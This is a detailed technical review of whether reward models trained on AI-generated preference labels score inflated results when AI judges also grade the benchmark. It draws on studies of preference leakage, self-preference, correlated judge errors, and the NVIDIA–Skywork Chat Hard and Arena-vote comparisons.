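The judge's errors alone wouldn't cause this reversal. If a reward model matches people on a share $p$ of pairs and its errors are independent of the judge's, its AI-judged score is $0.2 + 0.6p$. Because this score rises with $p$, the benchmark would rank such models correctly, given enough pairs, though it would shrink the gaps between them by 40%. The ranking fails when the comparison includes a model trained on the judge's labels.

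*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reports a real experiment that corresponds to the human-judged column. The researchers trained reward models on the same datasets with either the original human labels or labels from PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model. They then measured the models' pairwise accuracy on held-out human labels.

| Task | AI-labelled | Human-labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
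| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The invented gap falls within the measured range of 2 to 8 points. Lee and colleagues point out that part of each measured gap arises because the human-labelled models had training and test labels from the same pool, which gave them an advantage. They also found that the policies trained with the two kinds of reward model did about equally well with human evaluators, so a gap of this size need not carry over to the policy.

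### When errors are correlated

A classifier's errors are often correlated with errors in the labels used to test it. Researchers in medicine and remote sensing have long tested classifiers against imperfect reference labels, and they know the effect of this correlation well. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, reports that independent errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a test that detects 80% of true cases is compared with a reference test that detects only half of them. If the two tests miss cases independently, the apparent detection rate is still 80%, but it rises to 96% with a correlation of 0.4.

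Errors shared with the judge can also raise the score of the human-labelled reward model in the worked example. The model errs on 22% of pairs and the judge on 20%. If $o$ is the share of pairs on which both err, they agree on a share $0.58 + 2o$.

| Share of the judge's errors that the human-labelled model repeats | Its AI-judged score | Its human-judged score |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (independent errors) | 66.8% | 78% |
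| 50% | 78% | 78% |
| 80% | 90% | 78% |
| 100% | 98% | 78% |

So a model can gain up to 31 points on the AI-judged benchmark without agreeing with people any more often. This can happen even without training on the judge's labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features such as padding and flattery correlated positively with being chosen by trained preference models (+0.36) but slightly negatively with being chosen by people (−0.12). It also reports that these features were unevenly distributed between the chosen and rejected answers in human-labelled training data. A reward model can learn from human labels to favour padding, and if the judge also favours it, their errors will overlap.

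*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and a stronger one among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. If the human-labelled model's errors had a correlation of 0.21 with the judge's, a realistic level of overlap, it would score about 74% on the AI-judged benchmark, still 16 points behind the AI-labelled model.

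Correlation also matters for the AI-labelled model, and it gives defenders of AI labels their best argument. The model departs from the judge on 10% of pairs. If $d$ is the share of all pairs on which the model departs from the judge and the judge is wrong, the model matches people on $0.70 + 2d$ of pairs. Independence makes $d$ equal to 0.02, which gives 74%. But if the judge's errors are random, training on many labels tends to average them out, so the model would depart from the judge mostly where the judge was wrong. Once more than 40% of its departures correct the judge's errors, the model matches people more often than the human-labelled model does, and the AI-judged benchmark ranks the two models correctly. In the extreme case, where every departure is a correction, it matches people on 90% of pairs, well above the judge's own rate.

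The case for inflation therefore depends on whether the judge's disagreements with people are random or systematic. The consistency that defenders praise in GPT-4 suggests they are systematic. If a judge gives nearly the same verdict every time, its disagreements with people follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models in general. One Google model and one from the company Writer shared 99.87% of their wrong answers, with no publicly stated link between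 them.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself, just as a perfect reward model scores only 80% on the worked example's benchmark. Some judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company.

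### The preference leakage experiments

The most direct experimental evidence comes from *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *Preference Leakage* defines its title term by analogy with data leakage, in which test questions end up in the training data. In preference leakage, the overlap is between the model that generated the training data and the model that judges the result, so it can occur even when the training data and the test questions are completely separate.

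They distinguish three relations between generator and judge: the two may be the same model, one may have been trained on the other's output, or both may belong to the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini models.

In the main experiment, three models served as both generators and judges: GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The team used each set of answers to fine-tune two smaller "student" models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from the pretrained versions because the released chat versions might already have learned from another model's output. All three judges then compared pairs of students trained on different generators' answers, using Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

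A judge might prefer its own student simply because that student is better. The preference leakage score gets around this by comparing how two judges rate the same student. Write $W_{ji}$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. Then

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ji}}{2}, \quad A_j = \frac{W_{jj} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

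$A_i$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for student $i$, and the score measures how far each judge rates its own student above that average. (The subscripts in the paper's printed formula average one judge's ratings of both students, but its worked case uses the version given here.)

In that worked case, on AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above their average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. When there are no ties and the students are closely matched, the score nearly equals the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 18.3 points. That gap was large enough to change the winner,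 since each judge ranked its own student first.

| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −2.7% | 1.7% |

These are averages over the two benchmarks. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o with LLaMA-3.3 show that a shared source doesn't always cause leakage. GPT-4o clearly preferred LLaMA's students to its own. The team argues that GPT-4o favours LLaMA models' writing style and that the students inherited it. In support, they show that GPT-4 rated the older LLaMA-2 more favourably than people did in the MT-Bench data. They also added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth generator and judge. Its scores were between 10% and 15% when paired with GPT-4o or Gemini, and close to zero with LLaMA-3.3.

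They also varied the relation between generator and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation of generator to judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro as judges) | 8.9% |
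| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro as judges) | 2.8% |

The inheritance results are worrying for anyone who relies on documentation to rule out circular evaluation. A developer could train on data from a small open model without knowing that it had learned from GPT-4o, and still get almost the full effect. The fall from 8.9% to 2.8% is harder to interpret because the judges from a different series were also older and weaker. A judge that makes more random errors gives every student a win rate closer to 50%, which lowers the leakage score regardless of how the models are related.

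The main result held up under several checks. In a bootstrap test, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was clearly above zero. Rewording the judges' prompts changed the score from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard. An experiment in Chinese gave an average of 32.1%. The team first suggested that larger students cause more leakage, because Qwen-2.5-14B had higher scores than Mistral-7B, but in later tests within single model families, larger students mostly showed less. When the team diluted the generator's answers with human-written ones or with answers from many other models, leakage fell roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

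A leakage score compares one AI judge with another, so it can't show which of them differs more from human judgments. To measure that, the team had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority vote. Relative to those votes, Gemini favoured its own students most, GPT-4o less and LLaMA-3.3 least.

### What the judges respond to

Judges most likely favour their own students because of style and format. Li, Sun and colleagues trained BERT, a small text classifier, to tell from a student's answers alone which of the three generators had taught it. It was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance, so the generators had left clear marks on the writing. The judges did poorly when asked to recognise their own students' answers. On a question with two possible answers, GPT-4o was right 60.0% of the time, LLaMA-3.3 54.2% and Gemini 25.4%. Gemini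 was also the most biased towards its own students.

Leakage was smallest on mathematical questions, where an answer is right or wrong, and larger on writing and programming. This is consistent with an effect of style, which can influence a judgment more when correctness doesn't settle the comparison.

Preference leakage is easy to confuse with self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. In preference leakage, the judge compares two answers by other models and tends to favour the one from a model that learned from the judge. A leaderboard can avoid self-preference by not letting a model judge its own entry, but the judge may still favour other entries that learned from it. Those entries are hard to identify because developers often don't disclose what their models trained on.

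Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude choose among texts by all three without being told who wrote them. Each chose its own text 45% to 50% of the time, which alone is little evidence of bias. But ChatGPT and Claude chose Gemini's texts only 7% to 12% of the time, while Gemini chose them 45.3% of the time, and the quality of the texts can't explain why the judges differed so much. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether Gemini overrated its texts or the others underrated them.

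*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the difference between the score a judge gives its own answer and a "gold" score that stands in for the answer's real quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same measure for six unrelated judges. This removes any preference for those answers that AI judges have in common. The result was still positive for most pairs of judge and related model.

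The bias extends to a judge's relatives. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models from 2024 judge one another's answers, using different sizes of model so that no judge ever saw its own text. They model the support that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is a general tendency of the judge, $b_c$ is the candidate's strength, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support that this judge gives this candidate. The obvious test compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. With four families, this yields $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$ for family $f$, which mixes bias with strength. By this measure Qwen, the strongest family, looked very biased (0.160) and Yi, the weakest, not at all (−0.004). Comparing different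 judges' support for the same family yields $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and by this measure both families came out at 0.076.

On average, a model family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges. The effect didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs, though that check used labels from only two annotators, whose agreement was moderate. Familiarity statistically accounts for much of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, and adding predictability to the analysis reduced the effect by 61%.

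Models can be similar without being related. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are, adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. They had nine models judge answers from 39 models to questions with known solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models with similar mistakes, and the correlation between similarity and score was 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

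### Evidence outside the laboratory

Training data and judges often come from the same or related models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) calls this overlap typical of alignment work, where developers often use an off-the-shelf model or an earlier version of their own model as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all use GPT-4 as the judge, list models trained on GPT output.

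It is much less clear whether this distorts the published rankings. The team compared the order of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2 with their order on Arena, which is based on users' votes. If GPT-4 favours models trained on its output, they should rank higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Arena. But the case for leakage depends on Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Vicuna-33B, which amount to little more than one observation because they are three sizes of the same early chat model, trained on output from OpenAI's models. The two leaderboards also differ in their prompts and in how they treat length, and either difference could move a model a few places. Tulu-2-DPO-70B, also among the 41, would be a more relevant case for reward models, because its developers trained it on GPT-4's preference labels from UltraFeedback.

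A small test with newer models found no leakage. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, fine-tuned two models to coach dental hygiene students, using up to 3,800 dialogues written by Claude Sonnet 5. Leakage should have made judges related to Claude favour the coaches more, relative to other judges, as the coaches trained on more of Claude's writing. No judge met the study's criterion for such a bias. However, the criterion was strict, since it required the effect in both models, and the study had no coaches trained on another model's dialogues for comparison. The result isn't strong evidence that the effect has gone, but it is a reason not to assume that the 23.6% figure from 2024 models applies to every later judge.

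### Answers and labels

In the main leakage experiment, the generator wrote the training answers. When an AI labels data for a reward model, it usually chooses between two existing answers instead. One comparison in Li, Sun and colleagues is closer to this. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written data. Then, for each prompt in a sample from UltraFeedback, they had GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 each pick the better of two answers, and they trained one policy with DPO on each model's choices.

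| What the generator supplied | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Choices between two answers (DPO) | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four example answers in the prompt, no training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

Labels produced less than a quarter as much leakage as answers. The 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2 could be chance, because sampling error alone would be nearly two points if the judges disagreed on a quarter of its 805 questions. The 7.7% on Arena-Hard is less likely to be chance.

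The difference makes sense because a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, while a written answer shows the student its author's vocabulary, layout and phrasing. If judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, a student that imitates the judge's writing will benefit far more than one that has only learned which of two answers the judge would pick. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) nevertheless shows that preference labels alone can pass on a judge's traits.

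The study behind the 5.2% figure trained policies and no reward models, so the figure doesn't measure how much shared labels inflate a reward model's score. There is reason to expect a larger effect in a reward-model benchmark. A DPO policy has to turn what it learned from the labels into new text before the judge can react to it, whereas a reward model predicts the judge's choice both in training and on the benchmark.

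The leakage score also misses errors that the two judges share. Suppose the worked example has two AI judges, each matching people on 80% of pairs, and each judge has a reward model that matches it on 90%. If the judges' errors are independent, they agree with each other on 68% of pairs, and each reward model scores 90% with its own judge and 64.4% with the other, a gap of 25.6 points. If the judges share most of their errors and agree on 90% of pairs, the gap shrinks to 8 points. Yet each reward model can still score 90% with its own judge and 74% with people, so its score is inflated by the same 16 points. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 may well both favour long, structured answers, and DPO would have passed that preference to both policies without raising the leakage score.

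Other differences could make the effect larger or smaller. Li, Sun and colleagues tested one DPO set-up, and a policy that DPO has barely changed can't have learned much from the labels. PPO or best-of-n with a reward model might optimise harder for the judge's preferences, as best-of-1024 did in AlpacaFarm. The judge also sometimes labels its own answers, as GPT-4 did for part of UltraFeedback. A reward model trained on those scores would learn any self-preference in them, and may then favour answers that resemble GPT-4's. The DPO experiment didn't test this, since neither GPT-4o nor Gemini-1.5 wrote any of UltraFeedback's answers.

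A direct test would be to train two reward models from the same starting model on the same pairs, one with the judge's labels and one with human labels, then score both on new pairs labelled by both the judge and people. The test would measure the AI-labelled model's lead on the judge's labels minus its lead on people's labels. In the worked example that is 23.2 − (−4), or 27.2 points. The subtraction cancels overall differences in quality between the two models and in difficulty between the two sets of labels. Lee and colleagues' accuracies supply the human half of such a test. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares scores across benchmark subsets with different sources of gold labels, but it uses finished reward models that differ in much more than who labelled their data.

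## How AI-labelled reward models score when people supply the labels

If a reward model's score is inflated because AI labelled both its training data and the benchmark, the model should score worse relative to other models when people supply the benchmark's gold labels. Most published comparisons use finished models, so a difference in their scores can have several causes.

### NVIDIA's split of Chat Hard

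*HelpSteer2-Preference* (October 2024) makes the most direct of these comparisons. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared their best reward model, trained on human labels, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which Skywork AI built on Google's Gemma 2. The two had almost the same RewardBench score, 94.1 for NVIDIA's model and 93.8 for Skywork's, but on the Chat Hard section NVIDIA's model scored 85.7 and Skywork's 91.4.

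To find out why the NVIDIA model trailed the Skywork model on Chat Hard, Wang and colleagues sorted the category's six subsets by the source of their gold labels. The NVIDIA model was at most 2.2 points behind on the three subsets they classed as human-labelled, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the three they classed as GPT-4-labelled. They suggested that the Skywork model had learned to predict GPT-4's judgments, because its training data included OffsetBias, a dataset they describe as judged by GPT-4. They concluded that the two models are about equally good on Chat Hard after allowing for that bias.

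The percentages hide how small the subsets are. With the subset sizes that Lambert and colleagues give for RewardBench, they convert to whole pairs:

| Subset | NVIDIA's classification | Pairs | NVIDIA model correct | Skywork model correct | Skywork's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Manual | Human | 46 | 35 | 36 | 1 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | Human | 134 | 119 | 120 | 1 |
| LLMBar Natural | Human | 100 | 95 | 96 | 1 |
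| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 92 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 47 | 34 | 43 | 9 |
| MT Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 37 | 28 | 32 | 4 |

The Skywork model's whole advantage on Chat Hard is 26 pairs, and 23 of them come from the subsets classed as GPT-4-labelled.

Wang and colleagues don't report which pairs each model got wrong, but the totals limit the possibilities. The Skywork model missed only two GPTInst pairs, so the NVIDIA model got at most two right that Skywork missed, while Skywork got 10 to 12 right that the NVIDIA model missed. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance at most 1.3% of the time. The same calculation gives between 0.4% and 4.9% for GPTOut, depending on how far the two models' errors overlap. For MT Bench Hard it gives between 13% and 42%, so the four-pair lead there could easily be luck.

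MT Bench Hard is the only one of the six subsets in which GPT-4's grades determined the winners, so it is the only part of the comparison that measures agreement with GPT-4's verdicts. It is also the part that chance explains best. Researchers decided which answers were right in GPTInst and GPTOut, so the 19 pairs from those subsets need a different explanation.

### How LLMBar's trick pairs work

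Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar to test whether a judge can detect when an attractive answer ignores the instruction. The Natural subset contains examples from older preference datasets, edited so that one answer is objectively better. The other four subsets contain answers designed to mislead the judge.

For GPTInst, GPT-4 turned an instruction into a similar but different one, and ChatGPT answered the new version. The judge compared this answer with a correct answer to the original instruction, which usually came from a small LLaMA model or the source dataset. In an invented example, the instruction asks for uses of vinegar in cooking, and the judge must choose between a plain list of cooking uses and a polished list of cleaning uses. Neighbor works the same way, except that a similarity measure picks the second instruction from the same dataset as the first, so GPT-4 doesn't write it.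 For GPTOut, GPT-4 directly wrote a good-looking but unhelpful or wrong answer. For Manual, the researchers wrote the misleading examples themselves.

Zeng and colleagues then showed each candidate pair to four ChatGPT-based judges in both orders and threw out the pairs for which most of the eight verdicts were correct. They checked and edited the remaining pairs by hand. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the pairs.

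GPT-4's own results on these subsets are the best evidence against NVIDIA's reading. If the gold labels were GPT-4's verdicts, GPT-4 would score close to 100%. With a plain prompt, it scored 76.6% on both GPTInst and GPTOut. Zeng and colleagues also report how often GPT-4 kept its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers, and combining this with its accuracy gives exact counts. On GPTInst, GPT-4 was right in both orders on 66 pairs, wrong in both on 17, and changed its verdict on 9. The Skywork model missed only two GPTInst pairs, so it disagreed with GPT-4 on at least 15 of those 17. On GPTOut, GPT-4 was wrong in both orders on eight pairs, and the Skywork model disagreed with it on at least four of them.

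With better prompts, GPT-4 scored at most 89.7% on GPTInst and 79.8% on GPTOut. The Skywork model scored much higher, at 97.8% and 91.5%, so it can't have reached those scores by copying GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues also write that LLMBar's creators had noted a tendency to favour models trained on GPT-4 data. The LLMBar paper warns only that judges based on GPT-4 might have an unfair advantage on GPTOut, because GPT-4 wrote the losing answers there. The results show little sign of this advantage, since GPT-4 with a plain prompt did about as well on Manual (75.0%), where it had written none of the answers.

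### What the Skywork model learned from OffsetBias

The Skywork model is not a pure case of GPT-4 labelling anyway. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of its 81,973 training pairs:

| Source | Pairs | What decided the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | The listed annotator is GPT-4 |
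| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People's ratings |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Whether the answer refuses, and whether it should; the listed annotators are people |

The NVIDIA model and the model it is compared with were both trained on human ratings from HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's own dataset. OffsetBias makes up about a tenth of the Skywork data.

It is imprecise to say that GPT-4 labelled OffsetBias, because *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which no person or AI compared two answers to decide which was better. The team wanted to stop judges from preferring stylish answers with serious errors, so they generated such answers. For 3,062 pairs, they adapted the GPTInst method: GPT-4 wrote a similar but different instruction and answered it, while the correct answer to the original instruction came from GPT-3.5 or the source dataset. For the other 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Anthropic's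 Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong fact or a missing part, which is close to the GPTOut method. GPT-4 also checked that the two instructions differed, or that the flawed answer was wrong. The team then discarded pairs that two weaker judges had both got right, much as Zeng and colleagues had done.

So the Skywork model had trained on about 3,000 pairs of the same design as GPTInst, and the OffsetBias paper measures how much such training helps. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a judge, with and without parts of the dataset. Leaving out the 3,062 off-topic pairs cut the judge's accuracy on LLMBar from 81.4% to 67.2%, but its accuracy on MT-Bench comparisons fell only from 80.5% to 80.1%. They attribute the LLMBar drop to the similarity between their method and GPTInst.

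The same study tests NVIDIA's hypothesis better than NVIDIA's own test does, because it scored the judge against both people's votes and GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench answers. Adding OffsetBias to the training data raised agreement with people by 4.2 points, from 73.7% to 77.9%, and agreement with GPT-4 by 4.5 points, from 79.1% to 83.6%. If OffsetBias taught a model to predict GPT-4's judgments in particular, agreement with GPT-4 should have risen clearly more than agreement with people.

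The results by subset are less tidy.

| LLMBar subset | Without OffsetBias | With OffsetBias | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 81.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| Neighbor | 64.2% | 81.0% | 16.8 |
| GPTInst | 73.4% | 91.8% | 18.4 |
| GPTOut | 59.6% | 60.6% | 1.0 |
| Manual | 57.6% | 71.7% | 14.1 |

The gain on Neighbor is nearly as large as the one on GPTInst, although GPT-4 was not used to make the Neighbor pairs. Training on OffsetBias seems to have made the judge better at detecting off-topic answers, regardless of how the pairs were made. The NVIDIA model, with 70 billion parameters, already got 88.8% of Neighbor pairs right, which may be why the Skywork model had no real lead there.

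The Skywork model's nine-pair lead on GPTOut is harder to explain, because OffsetBias barely helped Park and colleagues' judge there. A reward model might pick up a shortcut that a prompted judge doesn't. GPT-4 wrote 7,460 of the 8,504 rejected answers in OffsetBias and also the losing answers in GPTOut, so a reward model could have learned to mark down GPT-4's style of wrong answer. Nobody has tested this on the Skywork model, and a lead of nine pairs is weak evidence for it.

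Reward models trained on far more GPT-4 labels also do badly on Chat Hard, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such labels raise scores on this section. Starling-RM-34B was trained on GPT-4's rankings and scored 57.2. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B, the base model for Skywork's reward model, on a public mixture of about 700,000 pairs, more than half of them labelled by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It scored 71.7, twenty points less than the same model trained on the Skywork data. When Park and colleagues added OffsetBias to an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, its Chat Hard score rose from 65.1 to 80.7.

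Another possible explanation is leaked test material. After the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in their Magpie data might overlap with the benchmark's, Liu and colleagues removed those pairs and retrained. The Gemma model's Chat Hard score fell from 91.4 to 89.9, a loss of seven pairs out of 456, while the score of a smaller Skywork model built on Llama rose from 87.3 to 88.4. Removing every pair with a matching prompt gave almost the same results. Leaked prompts may account for a few of the 26 pairs, but not for most of them.

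The GPTInst gap is therefore most likely due mainly to training on data in the test's format. That is a fair reason to discount the Skywork model's Chat Hard score, but it is not circular evaluation, because people checked GPTInst's labels. NVIDIA's comparison does not settle whether GPT-4's labels inflate scores, because only 37 of its 456 pairs are relevant.

### Sixteen thousand Arena votes

In the same month, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. PPE includes a larger human-labelled preference set, with 16,038 comparisons from Arena. They avoided AI judges to keep an AI's bias out of the labels.

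They started with 20 strong, popular chat models, most of them trained with RLHF, because they expected reward models to have trouble telling such models' answers apart. They drew 50,000 Arena comparisons in which each model appeared equally often, removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and sampled the final set from the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people. The prompts cover more than 121 languages, and a little over half are in English. The accuracies exclude ties.

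Nexusflow's Athene-RM-70B was the most accurate reward model, at 66.6%, and ArmoRM scored 60.6%. The table lists five other reward models, with the source of their labels, and two points of comparison.

| Scorer | Source of training labels | Accuracy on Arena votes | Rank correlation with people over the 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | – | 67.7% | 96.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | GPT-4 | 62.9% | 81.2% |
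| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Mostly ArmoRM, some people | 62.4% | 88.1% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | People and AI | 61.0% | 76.4% |
| Always picks the longer answer | – | 59.8% | 33.5% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | People | 59.3% | 86.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Mostly ArmoRM, some people | 56.6% | 95.5% |

The accuracies are much more precise than the Chat Hard scores. Even if a third of the votes were ties, more than 10,000 pairs would remain, and the standard error of each accuracy would be about half a point.

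Starling, which was trained on AI labels, scored 3.6 points higher here than NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which is ten times larger and was trained on the human ratings in HelpSteer2. If AI labels made a reward model agree less with people, Starling should have scored lower. A prompted GPT-4o beat every reward model in the study. These results suggest that AI labels can reflect much of what Arena users like, which fits the agreement studies that defenders of AI judges rely on.

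The result is weaker evidence about labels than it looks, because the people who labelled the training data and the people who voted on Arena judged answers differently. NVIDIA's labellers were contractors, hired through Scale AI, who rated each answer for correctness, coherence and other qualities under written guidelines. Arena's voters pick the answer they like. For their later dataset of direct comparisons, Wang and colleagues report that agreement between such contractors had a Cohen's kappa of 0.489 for the raw choices and 0.878 after outliers and close calls were dropped. A model trained on the clear cases that contractors agree on has learned a human preference, but it may not match an Arena user's preference on a close pair. Answer length also affects which models do well on Arena votes, and simply picking the longer answer beat Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

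Several people who worked on PPE also worked on Athene and Starling. They don't control how Arena users vote, but they are likely to know what those users prefer because they build reward models and study Arena.

### Reward models that favour certain policies

Frick and colleagues also used each reward model's verdicts to rank the 20 chat models, and the last column of the PPE table compares that ranking with the one from people's votes. Starling agreed with more individual votes than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, but its ranking was slightly further from people's. Although the Skywork Gemma model had the lowest accuracy in the table, its ranking was nearly the closest.

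This can happen because random errors cancel out in a ranking, while a steady bias for or against one chat model doesn't. A reward model can be right fairly often and still rank a few chat models several places too high or too low.

*CHARM* (2025) studies "model preference bias", in which reward models overrate the answers of certain policies compared with those policies' Arena scores. On the usual Arena scale, a policy 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their comparisons. If a reward model scores its answers higher 80% of the time, it probably overrates that policy.

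*CHARM* uses the Arena scores to build a corrected preference dataset. Training on this dataset improved reward models' results on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers independently of their content. The largest gains were on chat. The training also brought the reward models closer to human preferences and improved the policies trained with them. In a preliminary test, generative reward models, which write out their judgments, showed the same bias, though reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning were less affected.

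A bias of this kind would inflate a score if the AI judge favoured the same policies. But *CHARM* doesn't trace the bias to AI labels, and the bias could have another source. Park and colleagues point out that GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in the datasets that judge models commonly train on. Those answers tend to be long, so the models learn to favour long answers. This can happen even if people labelled the data, as long as they usually preferred GPT-4's answers.

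### The two rivals on human and AI labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested many reward models on the same seven benchmarks. Their results provide a second test of the Skywork and NVIDIA models, on thousands of pairs from PPE, which people labelled, and RMB, which GPT-4-Turbo labelled. The Skywork model is version 0.2, which was retrained without the overlapping prompts.

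| Model | PPE human preferences | RMB |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 63.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B (NVIDIA) | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.2% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge | 67.3% | 70.6% |

The Skywork model trails NVIDIA's by 0.6 points on human labels but leads by 4.5 points on GPT-4-Turbo's labels. The difference, calculated as in the direct test described earlier, is 5.1 points in the direction expected from inflation. GPT-4o and Claude show a similar but smaller pattern. They are almost level on human votes, but GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as RMB's judge, leads by 3.2 points on RMB.

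This is better evidence for inflation than the Chat Hard split, because an AI did supply the RMB labels. But OffsetBias is an unlikely cause. The reward model built most directly on it had the lowest RMB score of the eight older open reward models in the study, and one would expect a high score if the model had learned GPT-4's verdicts from OffsetBias.

Differences in safety training are a simpler explanation for at least part of the 5.1-point lead. RMB also tests harmlessness, while PPE's human-preference set has had potentially harmful conversations removed. The Skywork model trained on 6,709 safety pairs, whereas NVIDIA's preference data contained no unsafe content, so a lead on RMB's harmlessness questions would reflect training on the subject. The published averages for the two models don't separate harmlessness from helpfulness, so it isn't clear how much of the lead would remain without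 those questions. RM-Bench also shows a large gap between the two models, but there the NVIDIA model was 4.6 points ahead.

The Skywork Gemma model's PPE score is also uncertain. Frick and colleagues measured 56.6% for the original version, and the 2025 study measured 63.6% for version 0.2. The revision removed a few thousand training pairs, but this is unlikely to explain the seven-point increase, because the smaller Llama version hardly changed over the same revision, from 62.4% to 62.2%. A difference in how the two teams ran the Gemma model seems more plausible. Whatever the cause, the increase is larger than the gap that the comparison is meant to explain.

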